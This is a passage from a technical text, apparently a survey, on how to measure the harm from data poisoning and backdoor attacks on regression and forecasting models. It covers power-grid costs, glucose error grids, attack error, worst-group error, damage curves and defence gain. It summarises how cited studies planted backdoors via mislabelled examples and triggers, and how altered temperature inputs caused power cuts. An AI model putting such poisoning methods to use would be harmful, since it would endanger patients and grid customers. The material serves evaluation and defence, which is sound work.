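Attack A makes every error 5 units in size. If every prediction is 5 too high, the mean error m is 5, the variance is 0 and the MSE is 25. If half are 5 too high and half are 5 too low, m is 0, the variance is 25 and the MSE is again 25. The MAE, the maximum, the tail mean and the two-sided exceedance rate are also the same in both cases.

A company that buys fuel a month ahead would hardly notice daily errors of ±5 megawatts that cancel out, but a constant error of +5 megawatts would leave it with a growing stock of unused fuel. A constant error is also much easier to repair, because an owner with a few trusted records can estimate it and subtract it from every prediction, which doesn't work for scatter.

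The power company's poisoned line had errors of −4, +8 and +14 megawatts. Their mean is 6 and their variance is 56, so the MSE of 92 consists of 36 from the shift and 56 from the scatter. The error variance equals the variance of demand because the poisoned line is flat and no longer follows demand.

A mean error near zero is not evidence of safety, because large overestimates and underestimates can cancel. Counting each separately gives some protection. *Cost-Oriented Load Forecasting* (Zhang, Wang and Hug, 2021) reports an over-forecasting percentage and an under-forecasting percentage, which are one-sided exceedance rates with a limit of zero. On the company's three days they would be 67% and 33%. An error of 0.1 megawatts counts the same as one of 100 in these rates, so they show a change of direction but not how serious it is. A tail mean calculated separately for overestimates and underestimates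 would show both.

### Asymmetric losses

An asymmetric loss charges different prices for the two directions. In the simplest version, each unit of overestimate costs a and each unit of underestimate costs b:

loss = a × e if the prediction is too high, and b × |e| if it is too low

Suppose a surplus megawatt costs the power company $1,000 in wasted fuel and a missing one costs $10,000 in emergency supplies. The poisoned errors of −4, +8 and +14 then cost an average of $20,667 a day, compared with $7,333 for the clean line. If an attacker reversed the poisoned errors to +4, −8 and −14, the MSE would still be 92 but the average cost would be $74,667 a day.

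Statisticians call this the pinball or quantile loss. Raising a forecast by 1 megawatt wastes $1,000 if the forecast was already high enough and saves $10,000 if it was too low, so raising it is worthwhile until the chance of a shortfall drops to 1 in 11. The forecast that minimises this loss therefore includes a safety margin, and its mean error is above zero.

If a model has a deliberate safety margin, an attack that removed it would bring the mean error closer to zero and could also reduce the MSE, while making shortfalls much more frequent. The evaluator should therefore compare the poisoned model's bias with the clean model's bias rather than with zero.

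Real costs may not follow two straight lines. The company has a 3-megawatt reserve, so small shortfalls are cheap and larger ones are expensive, and its loss curve would bend sharply at −3 megawatts. Someone still has to choose the prices, and a loss based only on the company's bills would leave out the harm to customers who lose power.

### Weighting the cases that matter most

Errors matter more in some cases than in others. *On Regression in Extreme Regions* (2023) points out that extreme inputs are rare, so errors on them generally have a negligible effect on a model's overall error. If 1% of days are extremely cold and an attack raises the squared error on those days from 4 to 104, the MSE rises only from 4 to 5.

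The squared error-relevance area, or SERA, which Ribeiro and Moniz proposed in 2020, gives some answers more weight than others. The evaluator first assigns each correct answer y a relevance φ(y) between 0 and 1. For any cut-off t, SER is the sum of squared errors over the cases with a relevance of at least t. SERA is the area under the curve of these sums:

SERA = ∫ SER(t) dt, with t running from 0 to 1

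The integral looks complicated but reduces to a weighted sum. A case with a relevance of 0.7 is included for every cut-off from 0 to 0.7, so it adds 0.7 times its squared error to the area. Hence

SERA = Σ φ(y) × e²

*Robustness Evaluation of Regression Tasks with Skewed Domain Preferences* (2022) notes that SERA equals the ordinary sum of squared errors when every case has a relevance of 1. Because SERA is a sum rather than an average, it grows with the test set, so an evaluator should compare models on the same cases.

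Attacks A and B have equal MSEs, but their SERAs depend on the relevance of the four cases that B ruins:

| Relevance of the four cases | Relevance of the other 96 | SERA, attack A | SERA, attack B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 340 | 2,154.4 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 2,410 | 595.6 |

The weights determine which attack looks worse, so it matters who chooses them. *Model-agnostic Mitigation Strategies of Data Imbalance for Regression* (2025) describes a relevance function that interpolates a smooth curve between control points, which are answers with a stated relevance. It also lists as an advantage of SERA that it has no arbitrary threshold. SERA does avoid an arbitrary cut-off t, but the control points can be just as arbitrary. For electricity demand, an engineer could set them from the levels at which the grid comes under strain. If an evaluator instead derived them from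 how rare each answer is in the training data, the attacker could influence them, because poison changes which answers are rare.

*Model Optimization in Imbalanced Regression* (2022) notes that SERA is differentiable, so a learner can train a model to minimise it. An attacker could also try to maximise it, which would test how much damage is possible on the cases that matter most.

In SERA, the weight of an error depends only on the correct answer. If a patient's blood glucose is normal, the case may have low relevance, but a prediction that it is dangerously high could lead the patient to inject insulin unnecessarily. A measure that reflects this danger has to base the weight on both the prediction and the correct answer.

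### Error grids for blood glucose

Diabetes researchers use error grids for this purpose. The best-known is the Clarke error grid, which William Clarke and colleagues published in 1987 to assess home glucose meters. It plots the true glucose level on one axis and the measured level on the other, and divides the plot into five zones according to what a patient would probably do after seeing the measurement:

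| Zone | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | Within 20% of the true level, or both levels are below 70 mg/dL |
| B | Further off, but unlikely to lead to harmful treatment |
| C | Likely to lead to unnecessary treatment |
| D | Hides a dangerously low or high level |
| E | Would lead to the opposite of the treatment needed |

The evaluator places each case in its zone and reports the percentage in each. Suppose one patient's true level is 60 mg/dL and the prediction is 100, while another's is 160 and the prediction is 200. Both errors are 40 mg/dL. The first is in zone D, because the patient would see a normal number and leave a dangerously low level untreated. The second is in zone B. For a poisoned model, the most informative result would be the number of patients whose predictions moved from zone A or B into C, D or E.

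Clarke's team drew the zones from their own assumptions about treatment. The later Parkes, or consensus, grid used the judgements of 100 clinicians instead, so its grades depend less on one team's opinion. They are still opinions about likely treatment rather than counts of injuries. The zones also have sharp borders, as any safe limit does.

### The cost to the system that uses a prediction

The most direct way to find out what a wrong forecast costs is to simulate the system that uses it. Zhang and colleagues do this for electricity with the forecasting error percentage cost, or FEPC:

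FEPC = (C(ŷ) − C(y))/C(y) × 100%

Here y is the actual demand and ŷ is the forecast. C(y) is what running the grid would have cost if the operator had known demand in advance. The simulation finds C(ŷ) by scheduling the generators for the forecast, then adjusting the generators and batteries to meet actual demand, cutting off customers if necessary. Averaging the FEPC over many hours gives the mean extra cost.

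The damage from poisoning is the poisoned model's FEPC minus the clean model's. If costs would be $50,000 with perfect knowledge, $52,000 with the clean model's forecast and $60,000 with the poisoned model's, poisoning raises the FEPC from 4% to 20%. That 16-point increase equals $8,000 in extra costs.

Zhang and colleagues tested unpoisoned models on a simulated grid with six generators. They trained some models on squared error and others on loss curves fitted to the simulated cost of errors at each hour of the day:

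| Model | Trained on | Mean percentage error | Mean extra cost | Forecasts too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Squared error | 5.77% | 24.04% | 49.19% |
| Linear regression | Hourly cost | 5.89% | 21.59% | 53.50% |
| Neural network | Squared error | 5.36% | 22.27% | 51.51% |
| Neural network | Hourly cost | 5.49% | 19.21% | 54.25% |

The models trained on cost made slightly larger errors but saved money, partly because they tended to overestimate, which was cheaper on this grid than underestimating. An attack that turned the cost-trained neural network into the one trained on squared error would reduce the percentage error by about 2% but raise the extra cost by about 16%, so an evaluator who looked only at accuracy would think the attack had helped.

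Hours with larger errors generally had higher costs, so accuracy was still a useful guide across the day. Costs were low from hour 7 to hour 12, when the generators and batteries had spare capacity, and high from hour 15 to hour 19, when rising demand used it up. Poison that worsened afternoon forecasts would probably cost more than poison that worsened morning forecasts by the same amount.

The loss curves were fitted to simulated forecasts within 10% of actual demand. A poisoned model may make much larger errors, so the evaluator should rerun the grid simulation with that model's forecasts rather than extrapolate from the curves.

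### Power cuts as a measure of damage

Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, measured the damage that attacks on load forecasting did to a simulated power system with seven generators and real Swiss demand data. Their attacker altered the temperature forecasts fed to an already trained model, which is evasion rather than poisoning. Their results can't be used to estimate the damage from poisoned training data, but an evaluator could measure that damage in the same way.

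Altering temperatures by up to 4 °F raised the mean percentage error of three forecasting models from 1.5–1.7% to 9–13%. The consequences depended on the direction of the error. When the attacker inflated the forecasts, the operator started generators that it did not need. On some days the extra cost was four to five times the normal hourly operating cost of about $72,000. If that is the total for the day, it comes to roughly a fifth of a normal day's costs.

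When the attacker lowered the forecasts, the operator scheduled too few generators and sometimes had to shed load, which means cutting off some customers to keep supply and demand in balance. The study compared two ways of choosing the false temperatures over ten weeks:

| | Attack using a substitute model | Attack querying the real model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean percentage error, three models | 9.0–12.7% | 11.7–13.1% |
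| Days with load shedding | 27.1% | 31.4% |
| Days when demand rose or fell too fast for the scheduled generators | 90.0% | 85.7% |

The attack that queried the real model caused larger forecast errors and more days with power cuts, but fewer days when generators could not keep up with changes in demand.

In a follow-up study, *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2019) simulated networks with many connected locations and counted how many of 122 days had load shedding. No days did when the forecasts were unaltered. An attacker who knew the network's layout and could change temperatures by 5 °F caused load shedding on more than 100 days, and altering the forecast for just one location caused it on more than 40. Because the clean result is zero, the damage can't be expressed as a ratio to it, so the count itself has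 to serve as the measure.

Counting the days with power cuts treats a brief cut to one street the same as a blackout across a city. Measuring the energy that customers needed but did not receive, in megawatt-hours, would distinguish the two. Both measures depend on the grid as much as on the forecaster, because with a larger reserve, some of the errors that cause power cuts would only raise the fuel bill. An evaluator therefore has to state the reserve along with the damage, and test the clean and poisoned models on the same simulated grid.

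### Poisoned thresholds in smart metering

Research on poisoning has already used operational measures. Bhattacharjee, Islam and Abedzadeh (2022), in *Robust Anomaly based Attack Detection in Smart Grids under Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied a detector that looks for falsified readings from 200 household electricity meters. It summarises the readings in one daily statistic and raises an alarm when that statistic's running departure from normal crosses an upper or lower threshold. The detector learns each threshold by regression, fitting a flat line to past departures. Poisoned training data moves the thresholds apart, so someone can later falsify more readings without setting off an alarm.

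The distance that a threshold moves means little to an electricity company, so the study measures lost revenue:

loss in dollars = (watts falsified per meter × meters × 24 hours × $0.12 per kilowatt-hour)/1,000 × days undetected

If a thief lowers the readings of 120 meters by an average of 100 watts each, the company loses $34.56 a day, or about $3,110 over 90 days. The poison costs the company nothing until someone exploits the wider thresholds, so the measured damage depends on how much theft the evaluator assumes will follow.

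The second measure is the expected time between false alarms. Undetected theft cost the least revenue when the detector learned its thresholds with a Cauchy loss, which limits the influence of extreme records. But with clean training data, that detector raised a false alarm every 45.5 days, whereas one trained on squared error raised at most one in the year. After the researchers poisoned the meter readings, the Cauchy detectors raised one only every 104 to 115 days. Poisoning had widened the thresholds, which reduces genuine alarms as well as false ones, so a longer time between false alarms doesn't by itself show that a detector has improved.

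## Measuring damage confined to chosen inputs

The error averages, exceedance rates and tail means in the earlier sections all describe one test set, drawn from every kind of case the model handles. Targeted attacks and backdoors change predictions for only a small share of those cases, so the test set may contain few or no affected cases.

### Why an overall average misses the attack

Let q be the share of inputs that the attacker targets. The overall MSE is a weighted average:

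overall MSE = (1 − q) × MSE elsewhere + q × MSE on the targeted inputs

In attack B of the hundred-case example, with four errors of 23 units and 96 of 2, q is 4% and the overall MSE is 25. If the errors stay the same size but the attacker targets fewer cases, the damage soon vanishes from the average:

| Targeted share q | Overall MSE | Rise over the clean MSE of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 25 | 525% |
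| 1% | 9.25 | 131% |
| 0.1% | 4.53 | 13% |
| 0.01% | 4.05 | 1.3% |

In the bottom row, every targeted prediction is still wrong by 23 units. A rise of 1.3% could easily be mistaken for the ordinary difference between two random splits of the data.

In an early demonstration from finance, *Backdoor Attack and Defense for Deep Regression* (Li, Kesidis and colleagues, 2021), a neural network was trained to price a type of option, a contract to sell an asset at a fixed price. The network approximates a slower numerical calculation, which can provide the correct price for any input. The backdoor was a narrow region of market conditions in which the attacker wanted prices 50% too high. The attacker added 2,000 overpriced examples inside the region and, in some runs, correctly priced examples around it to stop the damage from spreading.

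| Training data | Clean test MSE | Targeted inputs priced at 1.4–1.6 times true value | Targeted inputs priced above true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 correct examples | 0.0307 | 0.4% | 52.6% |
| Plus 2,000 mislabelled | 0.0399 | 97.0% | 99.99% |
| Plus 2,000 mislabelled and 8,000 correct | 0.0315 | 96.5% | 99.99% |

Counting the correct examples, the attacker controlled 4.8% of the training set. The clean test MSE rose by only 2.6%, while the MSE inside the targeted region was about 21.6, nearly 700 times the overall MSE.

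Even the 2.6% rise in MSE probably came from slightly less accurate prices outside the region or from chance differences between training runs. The test set had 10,000 inputs, so a single targeted input with a squared error of 21.6 would have added about 0.0022 to the MSE, almost three times the actual rise. The test inputs were also spread evenly over the possible market conditions, and the region makes up roughly one part in 100,000 of these, so the test set most likely contained no targeted inputs. Li and colleagues could measure the backdoor only because they generated a separate set of 10,000 inputs inside the region.

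The 2.6% figure also comes from a case that is favourable to the attacker. With the same amounts of poison in a region of higher volatility, the clean test MSE rose by 21% and the success rate was 84.9%. Leaving out the correct examples in that region raised the success rate to 95.2% and lowered the test error, whereas in the first region it raised the test error. The paper gives one result per setting and no measure of spread, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

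### Attack success rate and attack error

Two measures describe how closely a poisoned model follows the attacker's wishes. For each of k targeted test inputs, let t be the value the attacker wants, ŷ the poisoned model's prediction and w a tolerance:

attack success rate = (number of targeted inputs with |ŷ − t| ≤ w) / k

attack error = (1/k) × Σ |ŷ − t|

The value the attacker wants can be the same for every input or depend on the input. In the option study, t was 1.5 times the true price and w was 0.1 times the true price.

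*Defending Deep Regression Models Against Backdoor Attacks* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents DRMGuard, a defence for models that predict numbers from images. The paper defines attack error and describes it as the counterpart of the success rate used for classifiers. A low attack error means a strong attack, because the predictions are close to what the attacker wanted. Since a low error usually means a good result for the model's user, readers can easily misread a table that shows attack error beside ordinary error without a reminder of the difference.

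The width of the band can decide which attack looks stronger. Suppose two attackers poison a car-valuation model, each targeting 100 cars. In the first attack, 90 valuations match the wanted value exactly and ten miss it by $5,000. In the second, all 100 miss by $300.

| | Attack error | Success rate within $200 | Success rate within $400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attack | $500 | 90% | 90% |
| Second attack | $300 | 0 | 100% |

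The attack error needs no band, but it lets ten large misses outweigh 90 exact hits. The two measures are related in the same way as the MAE and the exceedance rate. Writing S(w) for the success rate at tolerance w,

attack error = ∫ (1 − S(w)) dw

with the integral running over all tolerances from 0 upwards. A plot of S(w) therefore contains both measures and saves the evaluator from defending a single width.

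If a single band width is necessary, it should reflect what the attacker gains. An attacker selling overpriced options profits at 1.3 times the true price as well as at 1.5 times. In the option study, 3.5% of the targeted inputs fell outside the band, but nearly all of those were still overpriced. A one-sided band, such as any price at least 20% too high, would count them.

### The no-attack baseline

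A clean model's predictions also fall in the band sometimes. If the option study counted any overpricing as success, the poisoned model would score 99.99%, but the clean model would score 52.6%, because about half of any model's small errors are overestimates. With the band from 1.4 to 1.6, the clean model scores 0.4%, so the poisoning accounts for almost all of the poisoned model's 96.5%.

Attack error needs the same comparison. *BACKTIME* (2024), a study of backdoors in forecasting, gives it for a set of road-traffic data. The trigger is a short pattern in the recent readings, and the attacker wants the forecast to follow a chosen shape. The table lists attack errors in the units of the traffic data:

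| Forecasting model | No attack | Random trigger | BACKTIME trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesNet | 28.63 | 29.30 | 20.83 |
| FEDformer | 39.86 | 15.70 | 14.05 |
| Autoformer | 38.38 | 20.98 | 17.68 |

The random trigger left TimesNet's forecasts slightly further from the attacker's shape than they were with no attack, but it cut the attack error on FEDformer by 61%. A reader can tell from the middle column alone that the trigger worked better on FEDformer, but not that it failed completely on TimesNet.

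Du and colleagues leave this baseline out, marking the attack error of their unpoisoned model as not applicable. They could have measured it by showing the clean model images that contain the trigger and calculating how far its answers were from the attacker's value. Their other results suggest that this error would be about 15 degrees on their main task, estimating the direction of a person's gaze from a photograph of their face, if the clean model ignored the trigger. Four poisoned models came within 0.7 to 3.3 degrees of the attacker's direction and were 14 to 16 degrees from the true one, so the two directions must be about 15 degrees apart on average.

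### Hitting the attacker's value and harming the user

Attack error shows how well the attacker controls the model, but a user is harmed by the distance between the prediction and the truth. The two are linked by the triangle inequality. If D is the distance between the attacker's value and the correct answer, then

D − attack error ≤ error against the truth ≤ D + attack error

This holds for each input and for the averages. When the attack error is small, the harm is close to D. When it is large, the inequality allows anything from a correct prediction to one that is even worse than the attacker intended. Du and colleagues report both errors for one poisoned model and four attempts to repair it:

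| Repair | Attack error (degrees) | Error against the truth on triggered images (degrees) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.31 | 15.90 |
| ANP | 4.92 | 13.13 |
| Fine-pruning | 6.68 | 16.82 |
| Fine-tuning | 13.96 | 4.32 |
| DRMGuard | 15.36 | 3.29 |

A defence can raise the attack error without making the answers much more accurate. Fine-pruning made the attack error five times as large, but the answers were further from the truth than before. When the researchers altered the attack to evade their defence, the attack error rose from 1.51 to 5.71 degrees, while the error against the truth fell only from 15.99 to 15.01. In a driver-monitoring system, misjudging a driver's gaze by 15 degrees is about as dangerous as misjudging it by 16.

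Clean error, the error on inputs without the trigger, belongs beside both. Nguyen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *TimeGuard*, tested 13 existing defences on forecasting models and noticed what they call false wins, in which the attack error rises mainly because the whole model has become worse. They propose a combined score:

score = (a − c + 1)/2

Here a is 1 minus the undefended attack error divided by the defended one, c is the same quantity for clean error, and negative values of either count as zero. A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5. The score penalises false wins only mildly. A defence that multiplied the attack error by ten and doubled the clean error would score 0.7, even though its users' everyday forecasts would have twice the error. The score also ignores how far predictions on triggered inputs are from the truth, so a model that produced nonsense for every triggered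 input could score well.

Forecasting models often predict many variables at once, so an attack on some may also damage the forecasts of others. *BadTime* (2025) measures the error on untargeted variables while the trigger is present and finds an average rise of 0.9%, compared with 0.7% for clean inputs. Damage can also be confined to certain time steps. In *Beyond Immediate Activation* (2026), the attacker's pattern appears after a different delay in each variable, and the attack error covers only the targeted time steps. Averaging over the whole forecast would dilute this error, just as the overall MSE dilutes damage to a small share of inputs.

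### Errors by group

The damage may fall on a recognisable group of people, such as patients who need low doses. The evaluator can calculate the error separately for each group and report the largest, known as the worst-group error. An invented warfarin example, with errors in milligrams a week, shows how this can fail:

| Patients | Share | Clean MAE | Poisoned MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low dose | 10% | 4 | 9 |
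| Medium dose | 70% | 6 | 6 |
| High dose | 20% | 12 | 12 |
| All | 100% | 7.0 | 7.5 |

The attack more than doubled the error for low-dose patients, but the worst-group error stayed at 12 because the high-dose group was always harder to predict. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021), a study of clinical models, also notes that a worst case is hard to define when the best achievable performance differs between groups. Poisoning studies can easily solve this by reporting the largest rise in any group's error as well as the largest error.

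Small groups cause a second problem. Their average errors are measured imprecisely, so the worst measured average tends to overstate that group's true error. If 20 groups of ten patients all have a true mean absolute error of 8 mg, and individual errors have a standard deviation of 6 mg, the worst measured average will typically be between 11 and 12 mg. An evaluator can avoid this exaggeration by finding the worst group using one half of the test data and measuring its error on the other half.

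### When the affected group is unknown

Unlike a researcher running an experiment, the owner of a suspect model does not know which inputs the attacker targeted. Grouping patients by age and, separately, by race may miss an attack on older patients of one race. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) presents a method that does not require naming the groups in advance. The evaluator chooses a minimum group size, α, and the attributes that may define a group, and the method estimates the highest average loss of any group of at least that size.

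To measure the worst-group loss, the evaluator first fits a second model that predicts the original model's expected loss from the attributes. The worst-group loss is then the tail mean of these expected losses, which is their average over the fraction α of cases where they are highest. If the attributes identify every case and its answer exactly, this equals the ordinary tail mean of the individual losses.

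Coarser attributes give a lower figure. If the four ruined cases in attack B are among eight patients over 80, and age is the only attribute, the expected error for those eight is (4 × 23 + 4 × 2)/8 = 12.5 units. The worst 4% by age therefore have an expected error of 12.5, compared with a tail mean of 23. The lower figure better reflects the risk that a patient over 80 faces, but it understates how badly some patients fare, which the tail mean shows better.

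Li, Namkoong and Xia also set a limit on average loss and look for the smallest group size at which even the worst group stays within it. In the hundred-case example, if the limit is an average error of 10 units and any set of cases can form a group, that size is 10.5% for attack B and 22% for attack C. For attack A, groups of every size are within the limit.

In a test of the method on unpoisoned warfarin data from 4,788 patients, the loss in the worst 5% was as much as six times the average for all four models. A high worst-group loss is therefore poor evidence of an attack by itself, and an evaluator needs to compare it with the clean model's worst-group loss.

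Calculations of this kind cannot find a region that contains no test cases, such as the one in the option study. Li, Kesidis and colleagues searched for such regions directly. They started from the training examples with the largest errors and repeatedly adjusted the inputs to make the error larger. They found 15,847 separate peaks of error, six of them in or beside the backdoor region. Those six stood out because each had more than 1,000 training examples nearby, and a model should be accurate where it has that many examples.

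That search relied on a calculator that could give the correct price for any invented input, but nobody can look up the correct dose for an invented patient. An evaluator who has both the clean and the poisoned model could instead search for inputs on which their predictions differ most, which requires no correct answers. But large differences far from any training data would mean little, since even two clean models can disagree there. An owner without a clean model can run neither search, although a proven limit on how far poison can move a given prediction would help.

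### Averaging over many targets

Some attackers target a single input, such as one house. To judge such an attack, researchers usually try it on many randomly chosen targets and average the results. They have to create new poison and retrain the model for every target, because the attacker chooses the poison with a particular target in mind. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) points out that this breaks the usual assumption that the training data and the test case are independent.

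In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that the average success rate mixes easy and hard targets. They poisoned 1% of an image classifier's training data to try to make it put each of 100 aeroplane pictures into each of nine wrong categories, with eight trials per combination. The average success rate was 78.94%. But 58.67% of the 900 combinations succeeded in every trial, and 17.44% succeeded in fewer than 40% of trials, so the average described few combinations well.

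They recommend judging attacks on the hardest targets, since an attack that works only on easy ones is less powerful than its average suggests. That is reasonable for comparing attacks, but a safety evaluator usually needs results on the easiest targets. These are the worst case for the public, because an attacker who can choose among thousands of targets will choose an easy one. A homeowner who wants a lower valuation of his own house cannot choose another target, so his chance of success could be anywhere in the range. Publishing the full distribution of results across targets serves both purposes.

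Xu and colleagues could partly predict which targets were hard to attack. They retrained the clean model many times and recorded how consistently it classified each picture correctly during training. For pictures of aeroplanes, the attack succeeded 47.28% of the time on the most consistent pictures and 93.83% on the least consistent. The pattern did not hold on a dataset with 200 categories, where in one test the least consistent pictures were the hardest to attack.

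None of this evidence comes from regression, where a prediction can change gradually instead of jumping from one category to another. The false record in the power company's data gives some reason to expect similar variation, since it changed the forecast by 15 megawatts at 20 °C but by only 3 at 0 °C. But an attacker would choose different poison for each day, so this doesn't show that one day is harder to attack than another.

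In a proper test, the attacker would aim for the same shift on every target, such as 20% above the correct answer, at the same poisoning rate. If the attacker instead aimed for one fixed value everywhere, inputs whose answers were already close to it would look easy to attack. Xu and colleagues handled the equivalent problem by excluding the 1,135 of 9,000 combinations in which the clean model already predicted the attacker's category. A regression study would similarly have to exclude targets whose clean prediction already lies in the band.

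The study would then need repeated training runs for each target, to separate targets that are hard to attack from unlucky runs. If the attack error still varied widely between targets, the next step would be to test whether the vulnerable ones can be identified in advance from the clean model. An obvious candidate is how much the clean model's prediction for an input varies across retrainings, but this measure would have to work on several datasets before anyone used it to decide which patients or houses need extra checks.

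## Relating damage to the amount of poison, to detection and to defences

The harm an attack does depends on how much poison the attacker can add, whether anyone notices it, and how the owner treats the data before training. A single error figure for an undefended model at one poisoning rate doesn't show how the harm varies with these factors.

### Damage curves

A damage curve plots a measure of harm against the poisoning rate, starting from the clean model at a rate of zero. The measure can be an MSE, an exceedance rate, a tail mean or a cost.

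The shape of the curve relating damage to the amount of poison varies a good deal. Müller and colleagues found that average MSE across 26 datasets rose roughly in a straight line for five of their seven kinds of model. The exceptions were Huber regression and support vector regression, which limit the influence of outliers. For most of the five, MSE doubled at 4% poison. A straight line through that point gives 1.5 times the clean value at 2%, which matches the headline figure in their abstract, and 3.5 times at 10%.

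Other curves level off. In one of Jagielski and colleagues' attacks on a LASSO model of house prices, the MSE was 0.369 at poisoning rates of 12%, 16% and 20%, so adding poison beyond 12% did not increase the error. Someone who saw only the result at 20% would overestimate how much data the attacker has to control to do that much damage.

Curves can also cross, as in this invented example with two attacks on the same model:

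| Poisoning rate | 0 | 2% | 4% | 6% | 8% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSE, attack D | 4 | 10 | 13 | 14 | 14.5 | 15 |
| MSE, attack E | 4 | 5 | 8 | 14 | 23 | 35 |

Attack D does six times as much damage as attack E when 2% of the data is poisoned, but E does almost three times as much as D at 10%. A hospital that pools data from 50 equal contributors should worry more about D, because one dishonest contributor controls 2% of the records. A factory that gets a tenth of its sensors from one supplier should worry more about E.

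Small swaps of this kind appear in real results. Of two other attacks on the house-price model, the first had MSEs of 0.034 at 12% poison, 0.047 at 16% and 0.054 at 20%, while the second had 0.040, 0.047 and 0.052. This crossing may be due to chance, because there were only five runs and no measure of spread.

### The smallest harmful rate

The owner of a model often needs to read the curve in the other direction. The owner states a harm that would be unacceptable and looks for the smallest poisoning rate that causes it:

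smallest harmful rate = the lowest rate r at which damage(r) ≥ H

where H is the stated harm. If H is an MSE of 8, double the clean value, the rate is about 1.3% for attack D, reading between the tested points, and 4% for attack E. If H is an MSE of 20, attack E needs about 7.3% and attack D never gets there within the tested range. The evaluator should report that as "not reached by 10%" rather than as safe.

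The poisoning rate needed to cause a given amount of harm is easier to act on than an MSE, because an owner can compare it with the share of data that one contributor or supplier provides. The measured rate is optimistic, however. A better attack than the one tested would cause the same harm with less poison, so the measured rate is an upper limit on the minimum rate needed.

The spacing of the tested rates also matters. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested rates from 0 to 45% in steps of 7.5 percentage points, so their experiments can't show what happens at 1.7%, the average share of the warfarin data that each contributor supplied.

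### Removing data instead of adding it

Economists use a related statistic, which Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) define in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* as the smallest share of records that must be removed to change a conclusion, such as the sign of an effect or its statistical significance.

Finding the exact smallest number of records whose removal would change a result by a given amount is usually impractical. There are more than a billion ways to drop 4 records out of 400, and at one second per analysis, trying them all would take 33 years. Broderick and colleagues therefore estimate each record's influence, which is the rate at which the result changes as the record's weight in the analysis changes. They sort the records by influence and drop the most influential until the predicted change is large enough. They then rerun the analysis once without those records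 to check the prediction.

For the slope of a straight line, a record's influence is

(x − mean of x) × (y − line's prediction) / Σ(x − mean of x)²

The power company's four records, one of them false, gave a flat line at 48 megawatts. The mean temperature is 12.5 °C and the sum in the denominator is 275. The false record, 66 megawatts at 20 °C, has an influence of 7.5 × 18/275 = 0.49, the largest of the four. The method predicts that dropping it will change the slope from 0 to −0.49, but the slope actually changes to −0.9. The prediction has the right sign but is only about half the right size, because one record is a quarter of this dataset. *Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?*, which applies the method to gene data, notes that it works best when the dropped share is small.

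The method can be very accurate on large datasets. Broderick and colleagues reanalysed a trial of small loans in Mexico with about 16,500 households. The loans appeared to lower household profits by $4.55 a fortnight, with a standard error of 5.88. The method predicted that removing one household would reverse the sign, and it did, giving a gain of $0.40. This reversal is weak evidence of fragility, since the original estimate was not statistically distinguishable from zero. But removing 15 households, under 0.1% of the sample, produced a statistically significant gain of $7.03. Other findings they examined still held after they removed 5% or even 10% of the data.

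An attacker who only deletes records must leave a subset of the real data, whereas an inserted record can have any value the owner's checks allow. A single inserted record with an extreme enough answer can overturn a least squares result that still holds after losing 10% of its records. A high removal share on clean data is therefore no evidence of resistance to poisoning by insertion.

The statistic is more useful when the data may already contain poison. If an attacker changed a conclusion by inserting records, deleting those records would change it back. So if no removal of up to 3% of the data changes a conclusion, inserted poison making up 3% or less of the data cannot have caused it. This reasoning fails for altered records, because deleting them doesn't restore the originals.

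Showing that a regression's conclusion is robust requires proof that no small subset of the data overturns it, and failing to find such a subset in a search is not proof. *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2024) provides an algorithm that can give such proofs for least squares, and reports running it on economic datasets with hundreds of features and tens of thousands of records.

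A fragile result is not a sign of poisoning either. Broderick and colleagues show that when an effect is small relative to the noise, dropping a small percentage of records can reverse the finding, even if the model is correct and the data contain no gross outliers. When removing only a handful of records is enough, *Robustness of OLS to sample removals* (2025) attributes the fragility to extreme answers or correlated records. The two accounts are compatible because a small percentage of a dataset can be far more than a handful of records. In the Mexican sample, 1% is 165 households. For one dataset in the 2025 study, overturning the conclusion took over 50% more removals with Huber regression than with least squares.

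The statistic usually concerns a coefficient, but the method works for any result that changes smoothly with the model's parameters, such as a single prediction or the MSE on a trusted test set. An exceedance rate changes in jumps, so the method doesn't apply to it directly.

### Damage that nobody notices

An owner who spots poison before training can discard the data and keep using the old model. Suppose one attack would raise the MSE by 80 but the owner notices it 95% of the time, and another would raise it by 20 but the owner notices it only 25% of the time. If noticed attacks do no harm, the expected rises are 4 and 15, so ranking the attacks by damage alone puts the one with the smaller expected rise first.

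Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that most research on poisoned regression makes this mistake by assuming an attacker who cares only about damage. They score an attack on both counts:

score = w × effectiveness − (1 − w) × detectability risk

Effectiveness is the poisoned model's MSE on clean validation data. Detectability risk is a penalty based on how well the poisoned records fit a model trained on clean data, allowing for the usual scatter of genuine records. The two quantities have different scales, so the researchers rescale both so that neither dominates. The weight w (α in the paper) runs from 0 to 1, and at 1 only damage counts. They treat a weight of 0.3 as giving a stealthy attack that still does some damage, and 0.1 as giving one that puts stealth first.

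As expected, attacks with lower weights did less damage to undefended models. The weight is not a probability of detection, however, and because the rescaling depends on the data, a weight of 0.3 may correspond to different visibility in the loan and house-price data. The risk also describes what an attacker would expect before any real detector has examined the data.

An evaluator can measure detection more directly by running a specified detector and counting the poisoned and genuine records it flags. If it flags 30 of 100 poisoned records and 45 of 900 genuine ones, it catches 30% of the poison and wrongly flags 5% of the good data. The evaluator should report both rates alongside the damage, because a detector that flags every record also catches all the poison. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues instead present test error and the effect of defences on it, so a reader has to infer how visible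 the poison was from how poorly the defences worked.

### Defence gain

They measure a defence by its gain, the percentage by which it lowers the poisoned model's error:

defence gain = (undefended error − defended error)/undefended error × 100%

The gain is calculated from normalised MSE, but ordinary MSE gives the same value. A gain of 0 means the defence made no difference, and a negative gain means the owner would have done better without it.

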